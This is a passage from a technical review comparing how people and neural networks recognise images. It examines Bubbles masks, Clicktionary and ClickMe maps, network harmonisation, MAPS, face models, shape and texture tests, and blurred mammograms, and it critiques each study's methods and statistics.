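where $b_t(p)$ is how much of pixel $p$ the mask revealed on trial $t$. If a headlight was visible on 100 trials and the person was right on 90 of them, the headlight scores 0.9, well above the average of 0.75. A region is diagnostic if its score is higher than random reshuffling of the trials would usually give.

Each person did this for 13 views of each car, with 300 masks per view, for a total of 7,800 trials. People's diagnostic regions stayed fairly consistent as a car moved, turned or changed size, whereas AlexNet's shifted with the view. But people also disagreed about which regions were diagnostic, so an average map may not match any one person's. The experiments used only three cars, and the regions depended on which two were compared. When the two cars were more alike, people's regions varied more from view to view.

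Bubbles can miss features that work only in combination. Suppose someone recognises a car by the distance between its headlights, and each headlight is visible on 20 per cent of trials. If the holes are placed independently, both headlights are visible on only 4 per cent of trials, so the trials provide very little evidence about the pair. The method also assumes that a person relies on the same regions throughout thousands of trials.

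### Shrinking the picture until recognition fails

Another approach looks for the smallest piece of a picture that people can still recognise. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* describes the original experiment, in which Ullman and colleagues repeatedly cropped a picture or lowered its resolution until more than half of the participants failed to name the object. The last recognisable piece is called a minimal recognisable crop. A slightly smaller piece is often much harder to recognise, and the difference between the two recognition rates is the "recognition gap". If 90 per cent of people recognise the minimal crop and 20 per cent recognise the smaller piece, the gap is 0.7.

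The average gap was 0.71 for people and 0.14 for machine vision systems on the same crops. Ullman and colleagues concluded that people use features that the machines lack. But they had chosen the crops because people's recognition collapsed there, so people were bound to have a large gap. A machine's recognition might collapse just as abruptly on other crops. Other researchers later used a machine to search for crops where recognition collapses, and on those the network's gap was larger than people's.

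The same bias affects a study of video, *Human–AI Divergence in Ego-Centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations* (Rahmaniboldaji, Rybansky and colleagues, 2026). The researchers cropped 36 first-person kitchen videos and asked thousands of people to name the action. They split a crop further if at least half of the viewers recognised it, and called it minimal if each of its four parts was recognised by fewer than half. Across 14 actions, the average gap ranged from 31 to 43 percentage points for people and from −2 to +19 for a video model.

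By construction, people scored at least 50 per cent on every minimal crop and below 50 per cent on every part, so their gap had to be positive. Their gap is also a fall in the share of people who gave the right answer, while the model's is a fall in its confidence in the right verb. For the action "put", the analysis included crops on which the model's confidence started as low as 0.15, which is too low to fall by 35 points.

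### Asking people to point

Linsley and colleagues designed Clicktionary, an online game for two players, to find diagnostic regions in ordinary photographs. One player, the teacher, sees a picture 300 pixels square. The other, the student, sees a blank screen and tries to name the object. As the teacher moves the mouse, patches of 18 × 18 pixels keep appearing on the student's screen until the student names the object or gives up. Pairs score better if they need fewer patches. Averaging the patches over many pairs gives an importance map.

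To prevent some misleading strategies, each patch must touch the area around the previous one, so the teacher can't scatter patches over the picture or trace the object's outline. This also makes every map a continuous trail, even if the most useful regions are far apart. The game records what teachers believe will help somebody else, which may differ from what they use themselves. It also accepts "dog" for a border collie, although ImageNet labels dogs by breed.

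Different groups of players produced similar maps. For two sets of 100 ImageNet pictures, the maps from random halves of the players had average correlations of 0.88 and 0.79. (These are rank correlations over pixels.) Maps from VGG16 agreed much less with the human maps, and the extent depended on the attribution method:

| Map compared with the Clicktionary map | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The other half of the players | 0.88 and 0.79 |
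| VGG16, layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.33 |
| VGG16, class activation map | 0.10 and 0.06 |
| VGG16, sensitivity analysis | 0.03 |

The class activation maps had an advantage because Linsley and colleagues trained the extra layer these maps require and kept the version that agreed best with people. They concluded that people and networks use different visual strategies. That may be true, but all three methods describe essentially the same network, and its apparent agreement with people ranges from none to moderate depending on the method.

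On a separate set of pictures, the Clicktionary maps had a correlation of 0.14 with records of where people directed their attention when they had no task, so such records are a poor guide to which parts of an image people choose as diagnostic.

ClickMe is a later version of Clicktionary in which VGG16 replaces the student. It needs only one person at a time, which allowed researchers to collect maps for 196,499 ImageNet pictures, compared with 200 for Clicktionary. However, its maps are less reliable, with a correlation of 0.66 between maps from two halves of the players. Players could also learn to reveal the parts of an image that VGG16 recognises most easily, which would bias the "human" maps towards that network.

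### Eighty-four networks against human maps

Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, used these maps to compare people with 84 networks. The networks ranged from older convolutional networks to vision transformers, and some were trained without labels or to resist misleading alterations. For each network, they took the gradient of the output with respect to every pixel, rank-correlated this map with the ClickMe map for the same picture, and averaged the correlations over pictures. They then divided the average by 0.66, the agreement between two halves of the players.

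The network DenseNet121 had the highest score, 38 per cent, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25. Networks more accurate than DenseNet121 agreed less with people. ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, had the highest ImageNet accuracy at 85.8 per cent and scored 22 per cent. BagNet33, which combines evidence from small patches and gets only 63 per cent of ImageNet pictures right, also scored 22 per cent.

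Agreement doesn't fall steadily as accuracy rises over the whole range. Fel and colleagues draw the trade-off as a frontier, which is the best agreement any ordinary network reached at each level of accuracy. The frontier slopes downwards among the more accurate networks. The trade-off persisted when they shrank the maps by factors of 4 and 16, so fine-grained noise in the gradients doesn't explain it.

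Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so the average of all the ClickMe maps is brightest near the centre. To control for this, Fel and colleagues compared that single average map with the human map for each picture. Only 42 of the 84 networks agreed with the human maps better than the average map did, even though the average map ignores what is in the picture.

They found a similar trade-off with the Clicktionary maps. They then tested how people and networks use the regions, with 199 participants and 200 Clicktionary pictures, half of them of animals. They turned the pictures grey and revealed between 1 and 100 per cent of the important region, growing outwards from its most important pixel, against a scrambled background. Participants saw each picture for 400 milliseconds and had 550 milliseconds in total to press a key for "animal" or "not animal". A network's answer counted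 as "animal" if the most probable of the 1,000 categories was an animal.

This gives a curve of accuracy against the amount of the picture shown. Fel and colleagues scaled each curve by the accuracy on complete pictures and measured the distance between each network's curve and the human one. More accurate networks again tended to match people less well, and the best match among ordinary networks was BagNet33. This result is useful support for the trade-off because it doesn't depend on gradients. But the experiment showed networks the regions that human players had chosen, so a network that relied on other regions would need more of the picture to reach the same accuracy, even if it combined evidence exactly as people do.

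### Training networks to agree with people

Fel and colleagues then trained networks to reproduce the human maps, using what they call the neural harmonizer. It adds a penalty for disagreement to the usual classification loss:

$$\lambda \sum_{i} \Big\| \big(z(P_i(g))\big)_+ - \big(z(P_i(\phi))\big)_+ \Big\| + L_{\text{classification}}$$

Here $g$ is the network's gradient map and $\phi$ is the ClickMe map. $P_i$ blurs and shrinks a map to scale $i$, so that the network doesn't have to match imprecise clicks pixel by pixel. $z$ rescales a map to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the plus sign keeps only values above the mean, which restricts the comparison to the regions that matter most. (The formula leaves out a standard penalty on large weights.)

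For a vision transformer, agreement with ClickMe rose from 28.7 to 72.6 per cent, and ImageNet accuracy rose by 4 per cent. VGG16 and ResNet-50 also improved on both measures, while EfficientNetB0's agreement rose a lot but its accuracy barely increased. Part of the transformer's gain in accuracy could come from the training recipe. Fel and colleagues checked that the recipe without the penalty matched published accuracy, but they report this check only for ResNet-50 and VGG16.

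The higher agreement shows that the training worked, but it's weak evidence that the networks changed what they rely on. The score uses gradient maps, which the penalty changed directly, and a network's gradients can change a lot while its outputs stay nearly the same. However, Fel and colleagues tested on pictures outside the training set, so the networks had at least learned something general about where people click.

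The speeded animal test provides better evidence, because the training never used it. Harmonised networks matched the human curve more closely on it, especially the transformer. So the training changed both the networks' gradients and how much the networks benefited from the regions that people had chosen.

Fel and colleagues also followed the transformer's attention weights from layer to layer to estimate which patches the final answer drew on. The correlation between these attention maps and the human maps barely changed with harmonising, going from 0.393 to 0.38. The attention maps also agreed with people better than the ordinary transformer's gradient map did. Anyone comparing networks and people by attention would have concluded that the transformer was fairly human-like to begin with and that harmonising made no difference.

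### How MAPS compares networks with people

Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues (2025), in *MAPS*, compare a network's attribution maps with human recognition indirectly. They mask each picture by keeping the pixels with the highest scores in the map and painting the rest grey. Then they test whether the pictures people find harder in their original form are also harder when masked.

The task uses photographs from ten categories, such as bear, car, chair and zebra. A picture appears for 100 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen, and the participant chooses between the correct object and one of the other nine. Each picture's accuracy is the average over the nine alternatives. Image-level consistency is the correlation, across pictures, between these accuracies in two conditions. For example, if people recognise the bear in one picture 95 per cent of the time and the bear in another 70 per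 cent of the time, the second bear should still be harder to recognise when a consistent mask is applied to both.

Muzellec and colleagues first tested two simple kinds of mask on 40 pictures. One kept only the object, which they outlined by hand. The other kept the regions that people had needed in a Bubbles experiment with about 36,000 trials.

| Mask | Pixels visible | Accuracy | Consistency with original pictures |
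|---|---|---|---|
| Object only | about 9% | 0.93 | 0.38 |
| Regions from Bubbles | 20% | 0.83 | 0.56 |

(The paper prints 90.88 and 80 per cent for the pixels, but these must be the shares hidden. It describes the object-only pictures as having very few pixels, and the Bubbles masks never showed more than half the picture.)

Accuracy can be high while consistency is low because accuracy is an average, whereas consistency depends on which pictures people get wrong. Suppose one bear stands in the open and another among dark trees. In the original pictures, people miss the second bear more often because it blends into the trees. If both bears are cut out and placed on plain grey, their outlines show exactly where they are, and both become easy to recognise. Accuracy goes up, but the difference in difficulty between the two pictures disappears. An object-only mask therefore keeps enough to recognise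 the object but removes much of what made some pictures harder than others.

Muzellec and colleagues treat this as evidence that "use the object" is a poor account of human strategy. It seems safer to conclude only that the background affects how hard a picture is to recognise, since people could still identify the bear from the bear alone once they had found it.

The difference between 0.38 and 0.56 is also less certain than the paper's margin of ±0.04 for each value suggests. The usual standard errors for such correlations across 40 pictures are about 0.14 and 0.11.

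### Choosing a network and a method

MAPS requires choosing a network and an attribution method for the masks. Muzellec and colleagues considered 11 architectures, including AlexNet, ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and two kinds of vision transformer, and retrained only the last layer of each on the ten categories. They combined these networks with 12 attribution methods, including plain gradients, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and several kinds of ablation.

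For a given picture, changing the attribution method altered the map more than retraining the network did. This agrees with the earlier evidence that the method matters a great deal. The comparison may not be fair, though. If the retraining followed the same procedure as the rest of the study, the networks shared every layer except the last and were unlikely to produce very different maps.

To validate the approach, Muzellec and colleagues applied it to pairs of networks, where they could see both sets of maps. They paired each network with the one whose image-by-image accuracies were most similar, such as ResNet-50 with VGG19. For each of the 12 methods, they calculated two numbers:

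1. How similar the two networks' attribution maps were.
2. How well the two networks' accuracies agreed across pictures when both saw pictures masked with one network's map.

If the second number rises and falls with the first, they can use behaviour on masked pictures in place of a comparison of maps, as they need to do for people. For ResNet-50, the correlation across methods was 0.70. But they tried many mask sizes and reported the highest correlation for each network. With only 12 methods, the highest of a dozen independent correlations would average nearly 0.5 by chance. Neighbouring mask sizes give related results, so picking the highest probably inflated the correlation by less than that, but it still makes 0.70 weaker evidence.

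Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that a method is faithful. A method that traced the outlines of objects, regardless of what the network's later layers did, would give similar maps for both networks, and both networks would probably respond similarly to the outlines. It would then score well on both measures while showing little about why either network made its predictions.

To choose the best method, Muzellec and colleagues averaged the second number over all the pairs. Noise-tunnel saliency, which averages the gradients for many noisy copies of a picture, scored highest at 0.73. The lowest score was 0.66, for deconvolution, which alters the way signals pass backwards through ReLUs. Since all 12 methods fell within 0.07 of one another, the order of those in between can't mean much.

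### Showing the network's pixels to people

For the human experiment, Muzellec and colleagues used ConvNeXt, whose accuracies on the original pictures agreed best with people's, and tested 56 participants on masked versions of the 40 pictures. They tested only two of the methods, noise-tunnel saliency and deconvolution, so there are no human results for the other ten.

People's accuracy was still 0.84 when the noise-tunnel masks left only 5 per cent of the pixels visible. Accuracy and consistency declined faster with the deconvolution masks as they became stricter. This is the clearest evidence in the study that some attribution maps pick out pixels that are useful to people and others don't.

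With the chosen attribution method, consistency was lowest, at 0.40, when 10 per cent of the pixels were visible. The object-only pictures showed about 9 per cent of the pixels and had a consistency of 0.38. So with about the same number of pixels visible, the method reproduced the human pattern of difficulty hardly better than cutting out the object did.

Several other conclusions depend on statistical tests. The table compares the printed p-values with those calculated from the test statistics. A p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no true difference. A one-sided test counts only differences in the predicted direction.

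| Comparison | Statistic | Printed p | Recalculated p |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy, noise-tunnel masks against Bubbles | Wilcoxon, 0 | 0.016 | 0.016, one-sided |
| People's consistency, noise-tunnel masks against Bubbles | t(5) = 1.746 | 0.07 | 0.07, one-sided |
| ConvNeXt's consistency with people, noise-tunnel masks against human Bubbles data | t(5) = 0.432 | 0.684 | 0.68, two-sided |
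| ConvNeXt's consistency with people, noise-tunnel masks against deconvolution | t(5) = 1.888 | 0.009 | 0.12, two-sided; 0.059, one-sided |
| A network's consistency with monkeys, noise-tunnel masks against deconvolution | t(5) = 2.79 | 0.019 | 0.019, one-sided |
| A network's prediction of monkey neurons, noise-tunnel masks against deconvolution | t(5) = 2.91 | 0.017 | 0.017, one-sided |

The printed p-value of 0.009 is wrong for that statistic and may be a misprint for 0.059. Either way, the advantage of the best method over the worst is not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. This matters because Muzellec and colleagues use the comparison to argue that MAPS can select human-like explanations.

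A more basic problem is that the 5 in brackets comes from treating six mask sizes, all applied to the same 40 pictures, as six independent observations. If one method happened to suit these pictures, it would probably do better at all six sizes, and the test would count this as six pieces of evidence. Resampling the pictures and participants would show whether the difference is likely to hold for new pictures and new people.

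Muzellec and colleagues also claim that MAPS can match Bubbles without new human experiments. They base this claim on the third row, where a network's behaviour on its own masked pictures predicted people's accuracies on the original pictures about as well as human Bubbles data did. The test found no difference between the two (p = 0.684), but with only six related observations it could easily have missed one. If the claim holds, MAPS would require far fewer human trials, because it needs only people's accuracies on the original pictures, or about 4,000 trials for this set.

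The monkey experiments extend the comparison to two macaques doing the same task and to recordings from their inferior temporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects. A ResNet-50 trained without labels matched the monkey data best. The results favour noise-tunnel saliency over deconvolution, as the human results do, but they rely on the same six mask sizes.

Recognising an object in a masked picture also doesn't show that people use the same pixels when they see the complete one. A bear's outline might be enough to recognise it even if people ordinarily use its face. The masks always keep the network's pixels and remove the others, so they test whether those pixels are sufficient for people. Muzellec and colleagues describe this as a test of necessity too, but that would require removing the network's pixels and showing people the rest. The shape of the mask can also reveal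 what the object is. Linsley and colleagues foresaw this problem and stopped teachers from scattering patches.

### Do more accurate networks agree better with people?

On the original pictures, Muzellec and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the 11 networks' accuracy and their image-level consistency with people. They also found a correlation of 0.74 for a much larger collection of networks on a different set of pictures. This seems to contradict the trade-off that Fel and colleagues found. ConvNeXt agreed with people better than any other network in MAPS but scored only 22 per cent on the ClickMe maps.

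One study measured image-level consistency, which is whether the same pictures are difficult for people and a network, and the other used ClickMe to measure whether they depend on the same regions. Suppose people recognise zebras by their outline and a network by their stripes. Tall grass that hides most of a zebra will make the picture hard for both, so their accuracies can rise and fall together even though they use different evidence.

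A network's errors also tend to become more like people's as its accuracy improves. People get most of these pictures right, and their errors are mostly on a few that are small, dark or cluttered. A poor network fails on many pictures that people find easy. As it improves, those failures disappear first, so its errors become more consistent with people's whether or not it uses the same regions of the image as they do.

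The tasks also differed. The networks in MAPS chose between two of ten broad categories, whereas the gradients in the 2022 study concerned 1,000 categories, many of them similar breeds or models. To separate a husky from a malamute, a network may need details that aren't needed to tell a dog from a chair. As a network gets better at ImageNet, it could therefore rely less on the regions people click without becoming less similar to people on an easier task.

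The 2022 maps may also not represent the networks well. Fel and colleagues used plain gradients for all 84 networks because gradients need no tuning, but Clicktionary's results for VGG16 show how much the choice of method can change the score. Gradients may also describe newer networks less well than older ones. In the retraining tests described earlier, integrated gradients worked much worse on a vision transformer than on ResNet-50. If plain gradients have a similar weakness, the attribution method explains some of the decline in agreement, though probably not all of it, given the results of the speeded animal test.

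Both findings can therefore be true. The pictures that are difficult for better networks overlap more with those that are difficult for people, and there is reasonable but incomplete evidence that better networks rely less on the regions people consider important. To settle the second point, researchers could repeat the 84-network comparison with several attribution methods and check whether the order of the networks stays the same. They could also restrict each network to the options that people had, so that both sets of maps show which regions matter for the same choice.

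### The same place can hold different features

These maps and masks, like other heat maps, show only location, so people and networks could rely on exactly the same regions but use different information from them. If people recognised a zebra by the spacing of the stripes on its flank and a network recognised it by the texture of the hair there, every method in this section would record a match.

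Fel and colleagues have some evidence that agreement between networks and people about which parts of an image matter is a poor guide to whether they use those parts in the same way. Across the networks they hadn't harmonised, agreement with the Clicktionary maps correlated at only 0.21 with agreement on the speeded animal test, which was not significantly different from zero. That is surprisingly low, because the masks in the speeded test came from those same maps. The correlation for the ClickMe maps was 0.51, so location has some relevance, but a network can pick out the right part of the picture and still use it quite differently from people. An experiment to find out what each uses has to change one property, such as colour or texture, and keep everything else the same.

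## Do people use the same intermediate features as the network?

Ordinary photographs are poorly suited to such an experiment because shape, colour and texture vary together in them. Researchers have therefore built pictures in which they control each property separately, or filtered existing pictures to remove one. To study the network, they have usually examined its answers or the activations of its hidden units. They have rarely measured how much those units contribute to an answer, which matters because a network can compute a feature without relying on it.

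### Faces with adjustable shapes

*Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior* (Daube, Xu and colleagues, 2021) used a computer generator that builds realistic faces from two separate sets of numbers. One set controls the face's 3D shape, and the other controls its surface colouring, which the paper calls texture. On each trial, participants saw six random faces from the generator, picked the one most like a colleague they knew well, and rated its similarity on a six-point scale. Each of the fourteen participants did 1,800 trials for each of four colleagues, working from memory.

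Daube and colleagues also generated about 3 million pictures and used them to train five networks. All five shared a ResNet design but learned different tasks:

- placing pictures of the same person close together and pictures of different people far apart
- naming which of 2,004 people a picture showed
- naming the person and six other properties that the generator varied
- rebuilding the input picture after squeezing it through a narrow layer (an autoencoder)
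- rebuilding a frontal view of the face from a picture taken at any angle (a view-invariant autoencoder).

For each participant and colleague, a linear model predicted the participant's ratings on trials left out of the fitting, using the activations in a network's narrowest layer. Other linear models used the generator's shape numbers, its texture numbers, or the principal components of the raw pixels instead.

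The view-invariant autoencoder predicted people's likeness ratings best, closely followed by the ordinary autoencoder. Both did about as well as the true shape values. The texture values couldn't predict the ratings, so people were judging likeness by shape. The networks trained to identify people did worse than the autoencoders, and the simple pixel analysis came surprisingly close to the autoencoders.

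Good predictions alone don't show that a network and a person share a feature. Suppose two networks predict someone's ratings equally well, but one succeeds on the trials where face shape also predicts them and the other succeeds on different trials. Only the first is likely to share the shape feature with the person. Daube and colleagues measured how much the networks' predictive success overlapped with that of face shape, and found that the overlap grew as the networks' predictions improved. Adding the shape numbers to the autoencoders' activations didn't improve the predictions, so the activations already contained whatever shape information was useful.

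This overlap is weaker evidence of shared features than it seems. The rated faces varied in shape and texture, but texture didn't help predict the ratings, so a model that predicted them well from pictures had to rely mostly on shape.

The next analysis, reverse correlation, reconstructed the face that each person's or model's ratings seemed to favor. If someone tended to rate faces with wider jaws more highly, the reconstruction got a wider jaw. Daube and colleagues did this for every shape number, then exaggerated the result by the amount that produced the strongest response. For each model, they used its predicted ratings to choose a face on every trial. The view-invariant autoencoder's reconstructions had the smallest errors relative to people's. All five networks had smaller errors than the pixel analysis, but only the two autoencoders also correlated better with people.

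In the last test, Daube and colleagues made new faces by exaggerating either the shape features that mattered to people or the ones that didn't, and leaving the rest of the face average. They showed these faces from the front, turned 30 degrees to either side, aged to 80, or changed to the opposite sex. Twelve new participants said which of their colleagues, if any, each face resembled. The view-invariant autoencoder came closest to the participants' accuracy overall, with a clear advantage over the ordinary autoencoder on turned faces. The pixel analysis failed on turned faces, although it did slightly better than the view-invariant autoencoder on aged ones. These results are the best evidence in the study because they separate models that had looked almost equally good on the original faces.

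Daube and colleagues tested activations and behaviour, but not how much each feature contributed to a network's prediction. They fitted the linear model's weights to each person's ratings, and their attempt to get ratings from the networks without this fitting failed. The winning network had also learned to draw faces rather than name them, so it made no identity decision to which a feature could contribute. They established that one of its layers holds the shape information people use, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The weights have to be fitted to each person, because other people's ratings predicted a participant's behaviour less well than the fitted models did. Networks that learn to recognise faces may also depend on shape. *Face-trained deep neural network shows human-like shape bias in face similarity judgments* (Strehle and Tong, 2025), which also used a 3D face model,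 reports that one such network does.

### Do people agree best with the middle of a network?

A network computes simple features early and complex ones late, so we can ask which stage best matches people. Eberhardt, Cader and Serre (2016), in *How Deep is the Feature Analysis underlying Rapid Visual Categorization?*, showed 1,800 greyscale photographs to 204 people for 50 milliseconds each. Participants had half a second to say whether each one contained an animal.

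For each layer of AlexNet, VGG16 and VGG19, the researchers trained a linear classifier to make the same decision from the layer's activations. They measured the classifier's confidence by the picture's distance from its decision boundary, with a negative sign if the answer was wrong. They correlated this confidence with the share of people who got the picture right.

Deeper layers were always more accurate, and VGG16's top layer got 95 per cent right, while people got 77 per cent. But agreement with people peaked in the intermediate layers and began to fall about 70 per cent of the way through each network. VGG16 did better than people on snakes, worms and camouflaged animals, and people did better on typical views, such as a cat looking straight at the camera.

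Eberhardt and colleagues suggest that people rely on features of intermediate complexity in this task. A simpler explanation is that an intermediate layer resembles people because its accuracy is similar to theirs, since hurried people make many errors and deep layers make few. A control experiment provides some evidence against this, though it used only 300 pictures. When participants had up to two seconds to answer, their accuracy rose from 74 to 84 per cent, but the layer that most resembled them was no deeper.

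Later evidence is mixed. Tamura, Prokott and Fleming (2022), in *Distinguishing mirror from glass*, asked people whether computer-generated objects were made of polished metal or glass. On random images, even a classifier that used eight statistics of brightness and colour was nearly as accurate as people, so most models looked human-like. They then assembled images that people systematically misjudge, and searched thousands of networks for ones that made the same errors. Networks with only three layers matched those errors best. This fits the idea that people use moderately complex features, but the study compared the behaviour of whole networks rather than the layers of one network, and it tested the recognition of materials rather than objects.

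*Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* reports contrary evidence. It measured how well statistics of each layer's activations grouped textures into categories assigned by people, and in most networks the match kept improving with depth.

The task probably explains part of the disagreement. *Cortical representations supporting coarse and fine object categorization* describes an experiment in which people categorised synthetic images that matched a photograph only in the statistics of a chosen network layer. For some categories, people did better than chance even with the simplest of these images. They did best with natural objects and with coarse categories. Deciding whether an image shows an animal is a coarse judgement about natural things, so people may be able to do it with simpler features than they need to tell a beagle from a basset hound.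 The 2016 peak is therefore weak evidence about how people recognise breeds or other narrow categories.

### Features that people fail to learn

Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, tested whether people and networks pick up the same features when they learn new categories from the same pictures. They taught both to sort artificial figures into five categories. Each figure was made of segments, and each segment was made of coloured patches. The figure's overall shape indicated its category, and so did a second feature, such as the colour of one segment or a patch of a particular colour at a particular place.

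Test pictures then separated the two features. Some combined the shape of one category with the second feature of another. Others had their segments scattered at random, which left only the second feature. Someone who had learned only the shape would classify the conflicting pictures by shape and guess on the scattered ones.

People relied on shape when the second feature was a single patch, the colour of one segment or the average patch size. Their accuracy on the scattered figures was between 18 and 24 per cent, where chance is 20. It stayed there even when shape identified the category in only 80 per cent of the training pictures and the second feature did so in all of them. When the second feature was the colour of the whole figure, each of the 25 participants relied on one feature instead of learning both, 12 on shape and 13 on colour. ResNet-50 favoured the second feature throughout,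 and used it almost exclusively when it was more reliable than shape.

In a further experiment, Malhotra and colleagues removed the shape feature, so that nothing competed with the other features. The network learned all four. People did not:

| Only feature that identified the category | People's accuracy (chance is 20%) |
|---|---|
| Colour of the whole figure | 98.7% |
| Average size of the patches | 52.4% |
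| Colour of one segment | 21.5% |
| Colour and location of one patch | 17.5% |

Telling new participants which feature to look for didn't help, nor did showing each picture for three seconds instead of one and offering a larger bonus. Malhotra and colleagues suggest that people struggle to hold several colours or locations in memory and match them to categories, which is no problem for a network.

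The participants had a few hundred trials, while the network went through its training pictures repeatedly. People can learn local features with enough practice, as birdwatchers do when they tell two species apart by a patch of colour on the wing, and Malhotra and colleagues don't claim otherwise. The experiments tested only behaviour, but because the researchers built the features into the pictures, the answers show fairly directly which feature each learner used.

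In one variation, Malhotra and colleagues took a ResNet-50 whose earlier training had encouraged it to use shape, froze every layer except the last, and trained it on the new categories. The network still came to prefer the second feature when that feature was more reliable. The frozen channels responded to each picture as before, but the last layer's weights had changed, which altered how much each channel contributed to the prediction. Comparing people with the frozen layers' activations alone would have missed this change.

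### Shape, texture and whole objects

Researchers have often compared networks with people by using pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Of the answers that match either the shape or the texture, the percentage that match the shape is called the shape bias. It doesn't measure how well a network recognises shapes. A network that answers with the shape in 60 per cent of pictures and the texture in 30 per cent has a shape bias of 67 per cent. Another that answers with the shape in 20 per cent and the texture in 5 per cent has a shape bias of 80 per cent, although it recognises only a third as many shapes.

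*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem with pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. The pieces form a wolf in one arrangement, for example, and an elephant in another. Both pictures contain the same local detail, so an observer has to use the arrangement to get both right. A network's Configural Shape Score is the percentage of pairs for which it gets both pictures right. With nine categories, guessing would score about 1 per cent.

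They tested 86 trained networks. The best came close to people's score, and networks with similar accuracy on ImageNet could differ enormously:

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Configural Shape Score |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet33, which sees only small regions | 61.3% | 5.5% |
| Vision transformer ViT-B/16, trained on labels | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14, trained without labels | 84.1% | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained on pictures with captions | 75.0% | 77.8% |

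(The published scores are all multiples of 1/72, which suggests that the test has 72 pairs. Gaps of a few points between networks therefore mean little, but those in the table are mostly much larger.)

Training on pictures with altered textures greatly increased networks' shape bias but had little or no effect on this score. The training seems to have made the networks rely less on texture without making them better at combining parts.

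Doshi and colleagues also restricted attention in DINOv2, one block at a time, so that each patch could draw only on patches one or two steps away. The score collapsed when they did this in the intermediate blocks, but letting patches draw only on more distant ones had almost no effect. Restricting attention to nearby patches mattered less in the low-scoring ViT-B/16. This experiment tests what DINOv2's answers depend on, but it changes whole attention patterns rather than individual features. The comparison with people is still behavioural. It shows that some networks can now recognise objects from the arrangement of their parts about as well as people do, but they may represent that arrangement differently.

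Other tests still show a large gap between people and networks. Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) reports on a study in which Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues compared people with more than 200 networks, using altered versions of 240 pictures. The alterations included black silhouettes, patches of texture without an outline, and pictures filled with many small copies of an object. No network reproduced people's pattern of success across all the conditions, and every network did worse than people on silhouettes. Silhouettes remove the shading and internal detail that the anagrams keep, so a network could be good at arranging detailed parts and still fail with a bare outline.

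People also seem to be good at recognising both shape and texture. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, participants saw pictures with conflicting cues and were told to name either the shape or the texture. They named the shape correctly 87 per cent of the time and the texture 56 per cent. Five leading networks identified the shape in 35 per cent of trials and the texture in 27 per cent. The texture figures aren't really comparable, because a network gave only one answer per picture, which couldn't match both the shape and the texture. But even added together, the networks' figures come to 62 per cent, which is below people's accuracy for shape alone.

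Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that convolutional networks favour texture because of their architecture, and that more data won't change this. There is some support for the idea that architecture matters. *Hierarchical abstraction drives human-like 3-D shape processing in deep learning models* found that as objects drawn as clouds of points became sparser, a transformer's accuracy at recognising them declined gradually, as people's did, while another design failed abruptly. Transformers can also handle texture more as people do. In *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026), the activations of three vision transformers matched people's accuracy at picking out the odd texture better than those of VGG-19 did. But a transformer isn't enough by itself, since ViT-B/16 scored 24 per cent on the anagrams after training on labels and 78 per cent after training with captions.

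### Fine detail in mammograms

People and networks can also differ in the scale of the details they use. In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) blurred mammograms at nine levels of severity. Blurring removes fine detail (high spatial frequencies) and keeps broad patterns. Ten radiologists each read the same 720 examinations once, each at a random level of blur, so they couldn't rely on memory of a clearer version.

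Five training runs of the same network design supplied predictions at every level. To separate the effect of the blur from everything else, Makino and colleagues modelled the probability of an answer of "malignant" as

$$\sigma\big(b_g + \mu_n + \gamma_{s,g} + \nu_{r,g}\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ converts a score into a probability, $b_g$ is the baseline for lesions of type $g$, $\mu_n$ adjusts for examination $n$, and $\nu_{r,g}$ adjusts for how radiologist or network $r$ treats lesions of type $g$. The term of interest is $\gamma_{s,g}$, the effect of blur level $s$ on lesions of type $g$.

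For microcalcifications, which are tiny specks of calcium, blurring worsened the predictions of both radiologists and networks. This doesn't show that they use the same features, since the blur could have removed different details that each relies on. For soft tissue lesions, blurring made the networks less confident and less accurate at separating malignant cases from others, but didn't affect the radiologists. So the networks were using fine detail that the radiologists ignored, much of it outside the regions they had marked as suspicious. Pooling the two kinds of lesion would have hidden this difference.

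But the networks didn't need that detail. After training on blurred mammograms, they separated malignant soft tissue lesions from other cases about equally well at every level of blur. Some of the original drop in performance may therefore have occurred because blurred images were unfamiliar to the networks, a problem that also affects ablation. The study tested only behaviour, so it identifies a range of spatial frequencies but no hidden feature that responds to them.

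### Predicting brain activity through texture

Networks are good at predicting brain activity. Researchers show the same pictures to a person and a network, record the person's brain activity, and fit a model that predicts the recording from the network's activations. Many take accurate predictions as evidence that brains and networks recognise objects in similar ways.

In *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures*, Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (2024) tested another explanation using EEG, which records electrical activity from the scalp. They gave the network synthetic versions of the pictures that kept the texture but not the object's form. Activations from these versions predicted people's EEG responses to the original pictures just as well as activations from the originals. The network activity that matched the brain was therefore mostly about texture.

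*Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title. It also reports that making networks better at recognising objects doesn't reliably make them better at predicting neural responses. This is easier to understand if the predictions depend on texture than if they depend on the features that networks use to recognise objects.

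These results need not conflict with the experiments in which people relied on shape, because a brain recording, like a hidden activation, shows what a system represents but not what its decision depends on. People's visual cortex could carry a lot of information about fur while they identify the cat by its outline.

### What annotators said about icons

Of the researchers discussed here, only Ding and colleagues, who studied icons for abstract concepts, asked people about features chosen for how much they contributed to the network's prediction. They did this in the smaller of their two studies. The larger study is not evidence that people and networks share features, though it is easily mistaken for it.

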